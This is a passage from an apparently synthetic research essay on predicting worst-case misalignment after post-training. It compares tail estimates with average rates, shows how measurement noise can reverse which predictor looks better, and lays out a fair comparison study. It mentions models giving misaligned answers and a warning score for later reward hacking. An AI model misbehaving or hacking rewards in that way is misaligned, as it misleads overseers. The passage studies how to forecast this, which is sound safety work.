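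Getting the direction right is only weak evidence that the method works. Wang and colleagues tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. For the two instruction sets, where they list results for several values, the reported forecast is the highest rate at any positive α. Always picking the highest rate makes it impossible to predict a decrease, because α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. That would explain the failure on New York City. All these outcomes are average rates, and at least two of the three models were already instruction-tuned, so the method remains untested on worst-case behavior and on base models.

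Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, ran a much larger test, with 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 kinds of failure. They asked whether fine-tuning would significantly increase the share of misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions. One language model inspects the data, and another scores how strongly the data push toward misbehavior. A simple statistical model combines these scores with how often each failure emerged in other runs and how often the model being fine-tuned gave misaligned answers beforehand.

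On 426 test cases with new data sets and stronger models, the method had an AUROC of 0.80. The model's earlier rate of misaligned answers, used alone, had an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues attribute this low score largely to how they defined the outcome. They counted only increases, and a model that starts with a higher rate has a smaller measured increase for the same final rate. The result therefore does not show that average rates are bad at predicting a model's final behavior.

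A forecast based only on post-training data will be the same for every base model given that post-training. A developer choosing among base models therefore needs some measurement of each one.

### How noise can reverse the result

A tail estimate could be the better predictor and still lose a comparison because it is harder to measure. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation between models that reflects real differences. If the errors are random,

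observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the predictor × reliability of the outcome).

Suppose there is no noise in the outcome. A tail estimate has a true correlation of 0.8 with it but a reliability of only 0.4, while an average rate has a true correlation of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.95. The observed correlations are

- tail estimate: 0.8 × √0.4 = 0.51
- average rate: 0.6 × √0.95 = 0.58.

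The average rate appears to be the better predictor, although the tail is more closely related to the outcome. Doubling the number of measurements would raise the tail estimate's reliability to 0.57 and its observed correlation with the outcome to 0.60. The average rate's correlation would barely increase, reaching 0.59. Which predictor performs better can therefore depend on how many measurements are taken.

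Noise in the outcome lowers both correlations by the same factor, so it doesn't favor either predictor, but it makes a real difference between them harder to detect. Duan's results suggest this noise could be large. Between 57% and 67% of the variation in a single run's gains was specific to that run, even after allowing for sampling noise.

Noise also makes it harder to tell whether the tail adds anything once the average is known. Suppose the true tail and the true average in this example have a correlation of 0.7. Without noise, the tail would explain 64% of the variation in the outcome, and adding the average would raise that by less than one percentage point. With noise, the average alone explains 34%, the tail alone 26%, and both together 42%. A researcher could easily conclude that the average was the main predictor and that the tail added only a little, when the average predicted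 the outcome mostly because it was correlated with the true tail, which was badly measured.

Researchers can correct for measurement noise by making each measurement twice on separate samples, estimating its reliability from how closely the two results agree, and reporting both the raw and the corrected correlations. This does not fix consistent errors, such as those of a judge that always flags a certain kind of harmless answer.

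### A fair test

A fair test could work as follows.

1. Collect several dozen base models and give them all the same post-training, with at least two runs per model.
2. Draw 1,000 queries for the two predictors and 100,000 fresh queries from the same source for the outcome.
3. Before seeing any results, choose one tail estimate, one average rate, the judge, the prompt format and the sampling settings.
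4. Give both predictors the same computing budget, including the cost of training or tuning any proposal model. If the average rate needs fewer outputs per query, it can use the rest of its budget on more queries.
5. Measure the worst-query risk of each post-trained model over the 100,000 queries, then sample the apparent worst queries again so that lucky draws don't inflate the result.
6. Fit a forecast using the average rate alone and another using both predictors, and compare their errors on base models left out of the fitting.

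The outcome to predict should be the final risk, measured on a logarithmic scale because the risks may differ by many orders of magnitude. Using the change in risk instead would favor or penalize predictors for the same reasons as in the math and multiple-choice studies.

The last step tests whether the tail estimate distinguishes between base models with similar average rates, where averages were least useful. Beigi and colleagues did a similar check, testing whether their warning score predicted later hacking among checkpoints with similar current hacking rates.

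The main obstacle is the number of models needed. If the two predictors had true correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 with worst-case behavior and 0.7 with each other, and there were no noise, a study would need about 50 base models for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between them. Tice and colleagues had eleven models, which would be far too few, and reported a cost of $35,000 per model. At that price, 50 models would cost about $1.75 million before any testing.

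Researchers could save money by applying one post-training recipe to base models that are already public. But these models differ in size, training data and developer, and any of those differences could affect both the predictors and the outcome. Researchers could also use checkpoints from a single training run, as Bansal and colleagues did in their math experiments. Neighboring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so 50 of them would provide much less evidence than 50 separate models.

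### Which results would count for each side

There would be strong evidence for tail estimates if forecasts using both a tail estimate and the average rate had lower error on new base models than forecasts using the average rate alone, with equal compute and under more than one post-training recipe. The evidence would be stronger if the improvement also held among models with similar average rates. It would be weaker if tail estimates only correlated better with worst-case behavior than average rates did, especially if a few very unsafe models produced that correlation.

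If repeated measurements showed that the tail estimate was reliable but it still didn't improve the forecast, the case for average rates would be strong. If the estimate didn't help and was also unreliable, the test would show only that this estimate was not worth computing at that budget. An advantage that appeared only after correcting for noise would be a reason to develop better estimators, but a developer could not yet use it to choose a model.

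A short trial of post-training on each base model could forecast worst-case behavior better than either tail estimates or average rates. Duan's results make this a serious possibility, so the test should include such a trial as a third predictor, with the same budget.
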